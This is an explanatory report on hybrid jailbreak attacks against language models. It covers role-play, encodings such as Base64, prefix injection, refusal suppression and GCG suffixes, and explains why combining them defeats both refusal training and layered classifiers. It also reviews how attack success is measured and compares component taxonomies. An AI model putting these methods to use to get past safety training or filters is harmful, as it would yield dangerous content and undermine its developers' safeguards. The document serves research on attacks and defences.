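# Hybrid jailbreak attacks on language models and the components they share

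## What is a jailbreak, and when is it a hybrid?

A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a language model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. The model may be the one behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the request may be for malware, a fake news story or help with a weapon. Some jailbreaks use a single trick, but a hybrid attack combines two or more components, each of which could also be used in other attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, treats such combinations as the usual case.

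### Safeguards and access

Language models acquire their abilities and their restraints at different stages of training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a vast body of text. Much of that text comes from the internet, so the model also learns from harmful material. Developers then train it on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers, aiming to make it helpful, harmless and honest. The most visible result of this safety training is refusal, in which the model declines a request that it has the knowledge to fulfil.

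*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's refusal to a privilege boundary in an ordinary computer system, and jailbreaking to the step that gets an attacker across it. The paper distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page. The two often occur together, but an injected instruction needs no jailbreak if it asks for something the model would do anyway.

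Providers supplement the model's own refusals with other defences. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists filters that screen a prompt before the model receives it, safety instructions in the system prompt (the text placed at the start of a conversation), interventions while the model is generating, and checks on the finished response. Many of these filters are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another that examined responses without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past it by splitting a request into fragments scattered through harmless material, or by having the model answer in substitute terms that look harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the prompt. Anthropic's replacement evaluates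 each response together with its prompt. An attack on a commercial product may therefore have to overcome both the model's training and the filters around it, and a component that helps with one may not help with the other.

How an attacker can jailbreak a model depends on their access to it. With black-box access, an attacker can send inputs and read outputs, as any customer can. White-box access also includes the model's internals, such as its parameters and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would shift the output. An attacker without white-box access to the target can develop an attack on a surrogate model and then try it on the target, which researchers call transfer.

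### Three common tactics

In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to act as a character or an expert to whom the usual limits do not apply. The model may then treat the request as part of the game, according to Kumari in *Explained*, a newspaper primer. The request can stay in plain words while the attacker changes the text around it, either in the user's message or, if the attacker can edit it, in the system prompt, which models tend to trust more than anything a user types.

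Obfuscation changes the form of the request but leaves its meaning recoverable. The attacker might use a cipher, a rare language, odd spellings or a picture of the words. Timm and colleagues say this can work because safety training may have covered the new form less thoroughly, and because outside filters may miss it. However, disguise can also make the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions under two attacks that broke a request into fragments and also disguised the output. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of seven families of jailbreak, places role-play and obfuscation in separate families.

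An optimised suffix is a string, often unreadable, added to the end of a prompt without changing the request or its setting. The best-known way to find one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix to make an affirmative reply more likely. The suffix is a tactic because it is part of the prompt, while GCG is a search procedure, the component that generates, tests and selects candidates without appearing in the prompt itself. GCG needs white-box access to some model to compute gradients, but the suffixes it finds often transfer to other models.

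Any of these tactics can appear in a static attack, which the attacker fixes in advance, or in an adaptive one, which changes in response to the target. Timm and colleagues call an attack "dynamic", their term for adaptive, if the method observes the target and revises the attack accordingly. By this test, a single rewrite by another language model is static, and so is a follow-up message that the attacker wrote beforehand. GCG is adaptive when run against the target, but reusing the suffix it produces against a different model is static. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks out of its tests because of their cost, so its results measure resistance to static attacks only.

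### What counts as success

Researchers usually summarise a test as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another model.

An ASR means little without the number of attempts behind it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) critique a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31 on the same model. The higher-scoring method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the best one, while GCG had a single response. If a model complies with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 0.01 and *K* at 392, that is 0.98. The researchers also sent plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a small Llama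 2 model fifty times each under highly random settings, and reached an ASR of 0.83. They note that many of these requests were hardly harmful. A component that gives the attacker more attempts will raise the ASR even if it contributes nothing else, and providing more attempts is a large part of what search procedures do.

The measured attack success rate also depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judges over the same 1,040 responses from GCG attacks on two Llama models. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge and the model, while one researcher's hand labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was more vulnerable, though the difference between the models was statistically significant for only one of those judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak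 Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested three general-purpose models against human labels and found that they identified between 6% and 65% of the real successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four safety judges performed only slightly better than chance on average, but its sample was difficult because humans labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which removed the easy refusals.

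Comparing one attack with another does not cancel these errors. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected one-attempt ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured ASR is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each. The same can happen with two attacks on one model. If adding a suffix to a role-play makes the output more garbled, and the judge misclassifies garbled output as compliance, the combination will appear to beat the role-play alone because the false positive rate has risen, even though the true success rate has not.

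A universal jailbreak is one attack that works on many different requests, but definitions differ on how many. Cunningham and colleagues require consistent success on a majority of the target queries in a domain such as chemical weapons, whereas Timm and colleagues require an ASR above 75% in at least one domain. An attack that works on 60% of requests could therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not FAR.AI's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a graded scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the Forum's draft scores a jailbreak's scope from zero, for one that works on a single action or target, to three, for one that carries over to unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign. Some authors also use "universal" for suffixes that work on many models, which is a separate property called transfer.

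Results depend on the kind of attacker as much as on the threshold. By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the expert time needed rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two models released six months apart. In July 2026, FAR.AI found none among 1,500 static attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two organizations tested different models, but they also used different methods, as AISI's experts could spend hours devising a new attack for each model.

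### Four meanings of "hybrid"

Authors apply the word "hybrid", or a near synonym, to four different things, and a single attack can be several of them at once.

The simplest hybrid is a single input that combines several tactics, such as an encoded request inside a persona prompt. Timm and colleagues call any combination of two or more components a composite. Peláez-González and colleagues trace jailbreaks to three weaknesses (competing objectives, mismatched generalisation and lack of robustness) and define a narrower category, "mixed attacks", whose techniques must exploit at least two of them. Two tactics that exploit the same weakness would therefore be a composite but not a mixed attack.

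Elsewhere, "hybrid" means an attack that combines a tactic with a search procedure. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) pairs GCG with WordGame, which changes the prompt's wording, and with PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly refines a prompt based on the target's replies. Xu and colleagues mark 3 of the 34 attacks in their survey as working on both single tokens and whole prompts. Attacks of this kind are hybrid partly because of how the attacker made the input. Someone who sees only the final text may recognise a persona but be unable to tell whether a person wrote the text or a program selected it from thousands of candidates.

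A hybrid can also combine parts of several existing attacks. FAR.AI's components come mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and its testers usually rewrote them, reasoning that providers patch well-known prompts quickly. They reused the mechanism but seldom the wording. "Hybrid" in this sense describes where the parts came from, so an attack of this kind can look just like one whose parts are all new.

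Finally, the parts of a hybrid may be spread across messages or media. An attacker can set up a persona in the first message and ask a follow-up question several messages later, or put the request in an image and use the text to set the scene. A filter that examines one message or one medium at a time therefore never examines the whole attack. Length alone does not make an attack a hybrid. Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, moves from harmless questions towards restricted content over several exchanges, but it uses only one tactic, gradual escalation.

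Picking the best single attack for each target fits none of these categories. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60% of requests to one model and 10% to another, while attack B succeeds on 20% and 50%. Each averages 35%. A tester who uses A on the first model and B on the second can report 55%, but no input combined the two attacks, and neither made the other more effective. Without B, A's inputs to the first model would be the same. In a true hybrid, removing a component changes either the input or the process that produced it. The 20-point gain comes from selection and resembles the gain from repeated sampling that Chouldechova and colleagues criticise, where a request counts as answered if any one of many attempts works. Selection and search can be hard to tell apart because a search procedure also selects. But a search procedure in a hybrid generates or alters the inputs it tests, whereas a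 tester choosing among existing attacks leaves them unchanged.

### One attack in three parts

An attack might consist of a persona, an encoding and a follow-up question. The persona sits in the system prompt and gives the model a role. Timm and colleagues call a part like this an augmentation, because it supports the request without containing it. They would call the encoding a transformation, because it changes the form of the request itself. The attacker sends the follow-up after the model's first reply, to get more out of it. The harmful request is separate from these three parts, so a tester can run the same attack on hundreds of requests and compute an attack success rate (ASR). FAR.AI's own attacks always include a further part to carry the request, a "core strategy" such as a fictitious document with a gap for the model to fill. In this simpler example, the encoded request stands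 by itself.

The persona, the encoding and the follow-up are all tactics. The attack has no search procedure, and it is static because the attacker decides on the follow-up before seeing any reply. It is already a hybrid in two senses, because it uses the persona and the encoding together in one turn and adds the follow-up in a later turn. If the attacker took the persona from one published jailbreak and the encoding from another, the attack is also a recombination. If a program then rewords the persona until the target model complies, the attack combines tactics with a search procedure and becomes adaptive.

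Each test of this attack uses one particular persona with one particular encoding, a fully specified version that FAR.AI calls a variant. Another persona might do much better or much worse, so a single result is weak evidence about personas and encodings in general. The tester also has to decide whether to score the first reply, the second or both. Xu and colleagues have the judge compare the response with the original request instead of the disguised one, because the disguise may have changed the request too much for the judge to match it with the response.

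The parts were easy to name in this example because it was already divided into them. A real jailbreak arrives as a block of text or a piece of software, and one analyst may count a persona that forbids refusals as one component while another counts it as two. Can people or programs identify the parts reliably enough for their counts to agree? If they can, what does a match between two attacks mean? A shared encoding is a sign that two jailbreaks are related if one author copied the other, but not if each author used a cipher because it was an obvious thing to try.

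## Why can a combination succeed where each tactic alone fails?

Researchers offer two main explanations, and both can be true of the same attack. One is that a model has several weaknesses, and a combined attack can exploit more than one at once. The other is that a commercial product has several safeguards, so a tactic that defeats only one achieves little until the attacker adds something to defeat the rest.

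### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two failures of safety training, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to do all of the following: continue text plausibly, follow instructions and behave safely. An attacker can write a prompt for which the safe response does poorly on the other objectives. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker asks the model to begin its reply with a harmless-looking phrase of agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model complies because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is unlikely to follow such an opening in the text the model was trained on, so the model goes on to answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker forbids the wording that refusals normally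 use. This makes the model more likely to begin an answer, and once it has begun, it tends to continue.

Mismatched generalisation occurs when a prompt lies within what the model learned in pre-training but outside what safety training covered. Pre-training uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so the model acquires abilities that safety training doesn't cover. The paper's main example is Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read and follow a request in Base64, but its safety training probably contained few or no such requests. Role-play mostly exploits competing objectives, while ciphers and rare languages exploit mismatched generalisation.

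Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix either problem. The training objective for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, included a penalty for straying too far from the pre-trained version, so safety had to compete with pre-training even during safety training. Larger models may also gain new abilities faster than safety training can cover them. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not follow instructions in Base64, which protected it from an attack that worked on the more capable GPT-4. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which proposes a way to detect jailbreaks, still sorts attacks into the same two categories.

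### Single and combined attacks in 2023

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas in spring 2023 on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, all long superseded. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, took one response to each at the least random setting, and labelled the responses by hand. A response counted as a success if it was harmful and on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The table shows some of their results. Each combination includes everything in the one above it.

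| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% | 28% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Base64 | 34% | 38% | 3% |
| These three tactics combined | 56% | 66% | 0% |
| The same, plus restrictions on style | 69% | 84% | 3% |
| The same, plus a website format | 94% | 81% | 3% |

On GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, the three-tactic combination succeeded more often than any of its parts. That alone does not show that the tactics helped each other, because an attacker could have tried each one separately and kept whatever worked. When the percentages are converted back into numbers of requests, the three tactics succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests on Claude v1.3, so separate attempts could have covered at most 17. The combination succeeded on 21, including at least four on which every tactic failed alone.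 Four is a small number, though, and each rests on a single response. On GPT-4 the comparison is inconclusive, because the parts succeeded on 7, 8 and 11 requests and between them could have covered all 18 that the combination did.

The strongest combinations also worked on a larger set of 317 requests, which GPT-4 had generated and the researchers had not looked at before collecting the data. The longest combination succeeded on 93% of these requests against GPT-4 and 87% against Claude v1.3.

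Even the Base64 attack was a small combination, because it encoded the request and also asked for an encoded answer. On GPT-4, encoding only the request succeeded 9% of the time and encoding only the answer succeeded 6% of the time, but doing both succeeded 34% of the time. Wei and colleagues infer that a model's partly written answer influences whether it goes on to refuse.

Wei and colleagues ran controls for two of the tactics. Replacing the phrase of agreement with a simple greeting cut prefix injection's success rate on GPT-4 from 22% to 6%, and reversing the rules in refusal suppression cut that tactic's rate from 25% to zero. The content of the instructions therefore mattered, not just the extra text. The explanation in terms of training is more speculative. Wei and colleagues could not examine how OpenAI or Anthropic had trained the models, and they claim only "indirect confirmation"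 of their hypotheses. Studies of model internals can test the explanation more directly.

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) extend mismatched generalisation to combinations of tactics. They argue that a model may learn to resist each tactic separately without learning to resist them together, and that there are far too many combinations for training to cover. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an educational framing, an expert persona and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The educational framing alone had a success rate of 14.3%. Adding the self-assessment demand raised it to 71.4%, and adding the persona to both made no further difference.

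This is weak evidence for their explanation. Shida and colleagues wrote 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but their rates are the share of categories breached, so 14.3% means one category and 71.4% means five. They give no results for the persona or the self-assessment alone, so we don't know how well the model resisted either. They also propose that several simultaneous tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, but they did not measure this. Competing objectives could explain the same result, since an educational framing gives the model a reason to help.

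### A third weakness and ten mixed attacks

The optimised suffix, which is often gibberish and gives the model no rival goal, doesn't clearly fit either of the original two categories. Peláez-González and colleagues add a third weakness, lack of robustness, in which small changes to an input produce a large change in the response. A person would read a misspelt or slightly reworded request the same way as the original, but a model might refuse one and answer the other. They suggest this happens when safety training included too few examples of a kind of harmful request. Mismatched generalisation happens when safety training missed a kind of input altogether.

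They then list ten published attacks on text models that exploit more than one weakness. Three combine competing objectives with weak robustness. The first, a set of case studies on ChatGPT, uses role-play and deliberate misspelling. The second borrows programming operations, such as assigning parts of a text to variables, and adds typos. The third, ReNeLLM, paraphrases or reorders the request, then places it inside a ready-made scenario.

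Another three attacks combine mismatched generalisation with weak robustness. One study of ChatGPT added noise to words and sentences and also used inputs unlike those in ChatGPT's training data. The advICL attack gives the model several examples that the attacker has slightly altered. The third, on open models, forces the reply to begin with agreement and replaces negative words.

Two attacks, Wei and colleagues' combinations and FlipAttack, exploit mismatched generalisation and competing objectives without relying on weak robustness. FlipAttack changes the order of characters or words in a request, and uses worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and role-play to help the model understand the scrambled text. The role-play can therefore contribute even if it does not weaken the model's refusal, because it offsets the difficulty that scrambling creates.

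The remaining two attacks use all three weaknesses. One, based on cognitive overload, combines rare languages, paraphrasing and questions about cause and effect. The other adds a suffix found by random search to a human-written prompt.

The list shows that attack designers often draw on different weaknesses, but it does not show that this is why their attacks work. Peláez-González and colleagues classified the attacks from their descriptions and did not remove components to see what each contributed. Their classification is also open to dispute. For example, they treat a forced opening phrase as exploiting mismatched generalisation, while Wei and colleagues explain a similar tactic, prefix injection, by competing objectives.

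Peláez-González and colleagues also conclude that mixed attacks are the most persistent threat, because a defence against one weakness leaves the others open. The 2023 results give this some support. A popular role-play prompt called AIM succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 but on none to Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to resist harmful role-play. Claude was still vulnerable to the combinations that included Base64. But an attack can also do well without mixing weaknesses. AIM combines role-play with prefix injection, both of which exploit competing objectives, and on GPT-4 it succeeded more often than the three-tactic combination that included Base64.

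### An invented example with two safeguards

The explanation from layered safeguards requires only that a request has to get past more than one obstacle, so it does not depend on why the model's training fails. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes a growing agreement among major AI laboratories on layered defences.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an input filter passes 10% of harmful requests and the model complies with 5% of those, so the overall success rate is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. An attacker has two tactics. A disguise gets 60% of requests past the filter but does not change the model's compliance rate. A role-play raises compliance to 50% but does not affect the filter.

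| Invented attack | Passes the filter | Model complies | Succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Disguise | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Role-play | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Disguise and role-play | 60% | 50% | 30% |

A tester who tried each tactic alone would consider both weak. With only the disguise, most requests reach the model, but it refuses them. Role-play gets the model to comply when a request reaches it, but few do without the disguise. Used together, the tactics succeed almost a third of the time.

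The disguise alone adds 2.5 percentage points to the original 0.5% success rate, and the role-play alone adds 4.5. If these effects simply added up, the combination would succeed 7.5% of the time, but it succeeds 30% of the time. The remaining 22.5 percentage points are the interaction, the part of the result that the tactics' separate effects do not explain.

The size of the interaction depends on how it is measured. The disguise multiplies the success rate by 6 and the role-play multiplies it by 10. Together they raise it from 0.5% to 30%, a factor of 60, so a tester who compared ratios would find no interaction. In this example, neither tactic makes the other more effective against its own safeguard. A large interaction in percentage points can arise simply because the safeguards come one after the other, so it is not by itself evidence that the model is especially vulnerable to that pair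 of tactics.

The calculation also assumes that each tactic affects only one safeguard, and that the model is as likely to comply with requests that pass the filter only because of the disguise as with those that would have passed anyway. But the 10% of plain requests that pass may be the mildest. If the disguise lets blatant requests through too, the model may refuse more of them, and the combination would then succeed less than 30% of the time. It could also succeed more than 30% of the time, because the model's safety training may not cover a cipher that the filter cannot read.

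*An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) multiplies the failure rates of several defences to estimate how often they would all fail together. It notes that obfuscation might weaken more than one of them, although joint failures appeared to be rare in its stress tests. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), the prompt-refining method PAIR alone got past both kinds of safeguard, still succeeding more than half the time after the researchers added classifiers to a Llama model.

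The best direct evidence for the layered explanation comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), which placed filters before and after an open model. On a set of especially harmful requests, an existing persuasion attack never succeeded against the whole system, while an attack with a component for each safeguard succeeded 71% of the time. Without the filters, the combined attack did worse than the persuasion attack, so its advantage came from getting past the filters. But unlike the persuasion attack, it also adapted to the filters' decisions, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of combining components from the benefit of adapting them.

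### When combining hurts

A tactic that helps with one safeguard can make another harder to pass. In the invented example, suppose that having to decode the disguised request while playing a role halves the model's compliance from 50% to 25%. The combination's success rate then falls from 30% to 15%. This is still three times the rate for the role-play alone, so the attacker would keep the disguise. Adding the disguise would hurt the attacker only if compliance fell below about 8%, because 60% of 8.3% is roughly the 5% that the role-play achieves without it.

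Whether the loss counts as an interaction depends on when it occurs. If decoding lowers compliance only when the model also has a role to play, the disguise alone succeeds 3% of the time. Multiplying the tactics' separate effects then gives 30%, twice the combination's 15%, so the loss is an interaction. If decoding halves compliance with every disguised request, the disguise alone succeeds 1.5% of the time. Multiplying the separate effects then gives 15%, so there is no interaction. A tester needs results for each tactic alone to tell these cases apart.

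GPT-3.5 Turbo is a real and much more extreme case. Prefix injection and refusal suppression each succeeded on 28% of Wei and colleagues' requests, while combinations that added Base64 succeeded on at most 3%. The model hardly ever refused these combined attacks, but 97% to 100% of its responses were labelled unclear. The same attacks failed even with a harmless question, because the model could not decode the Base64.

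A more capable model may decode the request and still answer it badly, as Claude Opus 4 did when it lost accuracy under disguised attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) similarly found that many attacks relying on mismatched generalisation scored lower for harmful usefulness than their refusal rates would suggest. The paper suggests that ciphers and rare languages made the answers worse, and warns that this loss of quality may offer less protection as models get better at such encodings. Wei and colleagues did not score answers for quality, so their success rates would not have shown this effect.

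Adding a component can also make a request easier for a filter to catch. Peláez-González and colleagues note that perplexity filters, which flag text that a language model rates as improbable, can easily catch unreadable suffixes. In the invented example, a suffix might raise compliance from 5% to 50% but reduce the share of requests that pass the filter from 10% to 1%. The success rate would then be 0.5%, the same as for the plain request. Some search procedures avoid this by favouring suffixes that are readable as well as effective.

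One tactic sometimes erases another. If the first step introduces odd spellings and the second paraphrases the result, the spellings may disappear. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) had a language model rewrite harmful requests using two tactics in sequence. To catch such losses, it checked whether both tactics were still recognisable in the final prompt, using automated classifiers that agreed with human labels about 92% of the time. The study tried all 132 ordered pairs of 12 tactics on 520 requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek model. Only a small fraction of pairs did better than the stronger of their two tactics alone.

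Bugnot and colleagues call a pair of tactics synergistic if it succeeds more often than the stronger tactic alone, which is different from testing whether the tactics interact. In the invented example, the combination passes their test at either 15% or 30%, even if decoding has halved its effect. A pair could also pass without any interaction, if each tactic added a few percentage points and the gains summed.

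Their mostly negative result is more relevant to the model's weaknesses than to layered safeguards. They chose older models without the aggressive filtering of newer systems to see how the tactics affected each other. A disguise used mainly to get past a filter would have had little chance to help.

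## Which components do different attacks share?

Whether two attacks share a component depends partly on which list of components one uses. Bugnot and colleagues built their pairs from a list of 12 tactics, FAR.AI's tests in July 2026 drew on 67 components, and other researchers' lists range from 7 to 912 entries. The schemes also differ in what they divide. FAR.AI catalogued mainly tactics, the EasyJailbreak framework divides the procedure that generates and tests prompts, and the programming language h4rm3l treats each attack as a short program.

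### FAR.AI's 67 primitives

Timm and colleagues call each technique on FAR.AI's list a primitive. A composite combines two or more primitives, and a variant is a composite with every detail fixed. For example, one primitive presents material as structured data. A composite that includes it leaves the format open, while each variant uses a specific format, such as JSON or XML. Testers can run only variants, because a composite doesn't specify the exact text.

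Each primitive has one of four roles. The 23 core strategies embed the harmful request in another task, such as continuing a story or completing a document or a piece of code, and each works as an attack on its own.

The 21 augmentations change the conditions under which the model reads the request, but do not contain the request itself. An augmentation might give the model a persona, claim some authority for the user, forbid the usual wording of a refusal, or supply invented earlier exchanges in which the model appears to have complied. Removing an augmentation leaves a complete attack, though it may be weaker. Role-play is a core strategy if the scene contains the request, and an augmentation if it only tells the model who to be.

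The 17 transformations change the form of the content. Some encode text, for instance in Base64 or in ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Others replace letters with lookalikes or turn the text into an image. The 6 follow-ups are messages that the attacker writes in advance and sends after the model's reply, to ask for more detail or to exploit something in the answer.

A primitive acts on one or more of five layers of the model's input:

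- The system prompt holds standing instructions.
- The message history holds earlier turns, which an attacker can fabricate, including the model's own supposed replies.
- The user prompt usually contains the request.
- The tools layer holds descriptions of software that the model can call, along with the results. Models sometimes give these more authority than they give the user.
- The follow-up layer holds anything sent after the first reply.

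The same idea can appear in more than one layer. Two attackers might use the same persona, one in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and a filter that reads only user messages could catch only the second. It is unclear how much FAR.AI's tests varied the layers, because Timm and colleagues also write that each variant reached the model as a single user message, with optional follow-ups.

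To build a variant, FAR.AI's testers combined one core strategy with any set of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. They allowed only one transformation because models often could not understand text that had been transformed several times. The 21 augmentations can form 2^21, or about 2.1 million, different sets, and pairing each set with each of the 23 core strategies gives about 48 million combinations. The 18 choices of transformation (counting none) and 7 choices of follow-up raise the total to about 6 billion. Some components cannot be used together, and Timm and colleagues put the number of valid variants at over 100 million.

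The 100 million variants are combinations of the same 67 ideas, and the number is that large mostly because of the 21 on-off choices. Two variants that differ by a single augmentation count separately even if the augmentation has no effect. Timm and colleagues do not claim that the list of 67 is exhaustive, and it contains no adaptive methods.

### One cycle of EasyJailbreak

*EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from search procedures. It rebuilds 12 attacks, most from 2023, in a common software framework with four kinds of component: selectors, mutators, constraints and evaluators. The user supplies the harmful requests and, if an attack needs them, "seeds" (starting templates for the prompt).

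ReNeLLM, one of the mixed attacks in Peláez-González and colleagues' list, uses all four parts. The selector picks a candidate from the pool at random. A mutator then changes it, perhaps by rephrasing it, misspelling its sensitive words or altering the sentence structure. As the constraint, a language model checks the new version and discards it if rewriting has removed its harmful meaning. The surviving version goes to the target model, and the evaluator, also a language model, judges the reply. If the attempt failed, another cycle can begin.

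The selector matters most when mutators produce many candidates. ReNeLLM, for example, has six mutators. If each made one new version of every candidate, a single prompt would become 6 after one round, 36 after two and 216 after three. Choosing candidates at random limits their number but doesn't use the results of earlier attempts. Some attacks instead use bandit algorithms, which balance trying new candidates against reusing ones that have worked well.

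GCG, the search procedure behind many optimised suffixes, fits the same framework. Its mutator uses gradients to swap tokens, its selector keeps the candidate that brings the model closest to a chosen reply, and its evaluator checks whether the reply begins with the expected words. ReNeLLM has a similar structure but uses none of these components.

Evaluators recur most often in Zhou and colleagues' list of the components of all 12 attacks. The 12 attacks use only five evaluators between them, and ten attacks use one that at least one other attack also uses. Three attacks, ReNeLLM, GPTFUZZER and AutoDAN, use rephrasing as a mutator. Only four attacks have a selector, and most have no constraint.

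Some of this sharing comes from the framework itself. Wei and colleagues labelled the responses to their 2023 attacks by hand, but EasyJailbreak's version of those attacks uses the same language-model evaluator as four others in the framework. Attacks that share an evaluator in the list may therefore not have shared one originally.

The choice of evaluator can also change an attack's outcome. If an attack stops at the first apparent success, a false positive ends the search with a prompt that does not work. Zhou and colleagues tested evaluators on 400 responses that people had labelled, and found that a rule-based evaluator wrongly counted 40% of the failures as successes. GPT-4 Turbo wrongly counted only 7%, but it took 12 minutes, compared with one second for the rule-based evaluator.

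EasyJailbreak is less useful for describing what the prompts contain. A role-play template is usually a seed, which counts as an input rather than one of the four parts. ICA, an attack that shows the model worked examples to influence its answer, is listed with only an evaluator, although FAR.AI would count invented examples of compliance as an augmentation. EasyJailbreak also classes both Base64 encoding and crossover, which combines parts of two candidates to make a new one, as mutators. In this report, Base64 is a tactic and crossover is part of a search procedure.

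### Attacks as programs in h4rm3l

In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) define an attack as a function that takes a request as text and returns the text to send to the model. They build these functions from smaller ones, which they also call primitives. Each primitive has parameters, such as the words to add or the cipher to use, and a complete attack is a valid Python expression.

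Suppose *e* encodes a text and *r* puts a role-play around it. For a request *x*, the attack *r*(*e*(*x*)) encodes the request, then adds a readable role-play around it. The attack *e*(*r*(*x*)) adds the role-play first, then encodes the whole text, so the model has to decode it before it can follow the role-play. The notation distinguishes these two attacks, while a list of their tactics would not.

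It also separates an attack from the request it carries. If *p* is the whole attack, the model receives *p*(*x*) for any request *x*.

Doumbouya and colleagues claim that h4rm3l can represent every transformation of text, and hence every black-box attack. One of its generic primitives adds text before or after the prompt, and another runs any Python function the user supplies. The claim about transformations is true, mainly because of the Python primitive. A user could put an entire search procedure inside it, including calls to other language models, and the attack would still appear as a single component.

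The claim about black-box attacks is harder to accept. Crescendo is a black-box attack because it needs only ordinary access to a chatbot, but it unfolds over several exchanges. A h4rm3l program returns one piece of text, so it cannot represent a message sent after the model's reply. A single string does not separate the system prompt from the user's message or include an image. The notation can represent an optimised suffix as a fixed string added to the end, but not the gradients used to find it. Doumbouya and colleagues also built an automated search for effective programs, but the search itself is not expressed in the notation.

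### The same attack under three schemes

The table compares the schemes and applies each to the earlier example of an attack with a persona in the system prompt, an encoded request and a prepared follow-up.

| Scheme | What counts as a unit | What it leaves out | The example attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | A reusable technique with a role and one or more input layers | Search procedures and other adaptive methods | An augmentation, a transformation and a follow-up |
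| EasyJailbreak | A step in generating, filtering or judging prompts | The content of the starting templates | The encoding is a mutator, the persona is part of a seed, and the follow-up has no step of its own; an evaluator judges the result |
| h4rm3l | A function that turns one text into another | Later turns, images, the division between system and user text, and any search that produced the attack | Two functions, one for the persona and one for the encoding; the follow-up is missing |

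This attack has three components under FAR.AI's scheme and two each under EasyJailbreak's and h4rm3l's. The encoding is the only component common to all three schemes. The second component is the evaluator in EasyJailbreak and the persona in h4rm3l.

Role-play, encodings such as Base64, and translation into other languages appear in all three schemes, although EasyJailbreak puts most role-play in its seeds. This overlap is limited evidence that the tactics are popular. All three schemes draw on published attacks, and both EasyJailbreak and h4rm3l include techniques from Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper, so a tactic that appears in all three may have come from a single source. None of the schemes includes data on how often attackers use each tactic.

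### What 82.5% shared code means

Counting lines of code is a more concrete way to look for shared parts. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn 30 published attacks into modules for a common framework. Twenty-two of these attacks had usable original code, in 19 codebases. Rewriting this code for the framework cut the total from 22,714 lines to 9,549, a reduction of 58%. Fang and colleagues also report that, on average, 82.5% of the code behind each attack was shared.

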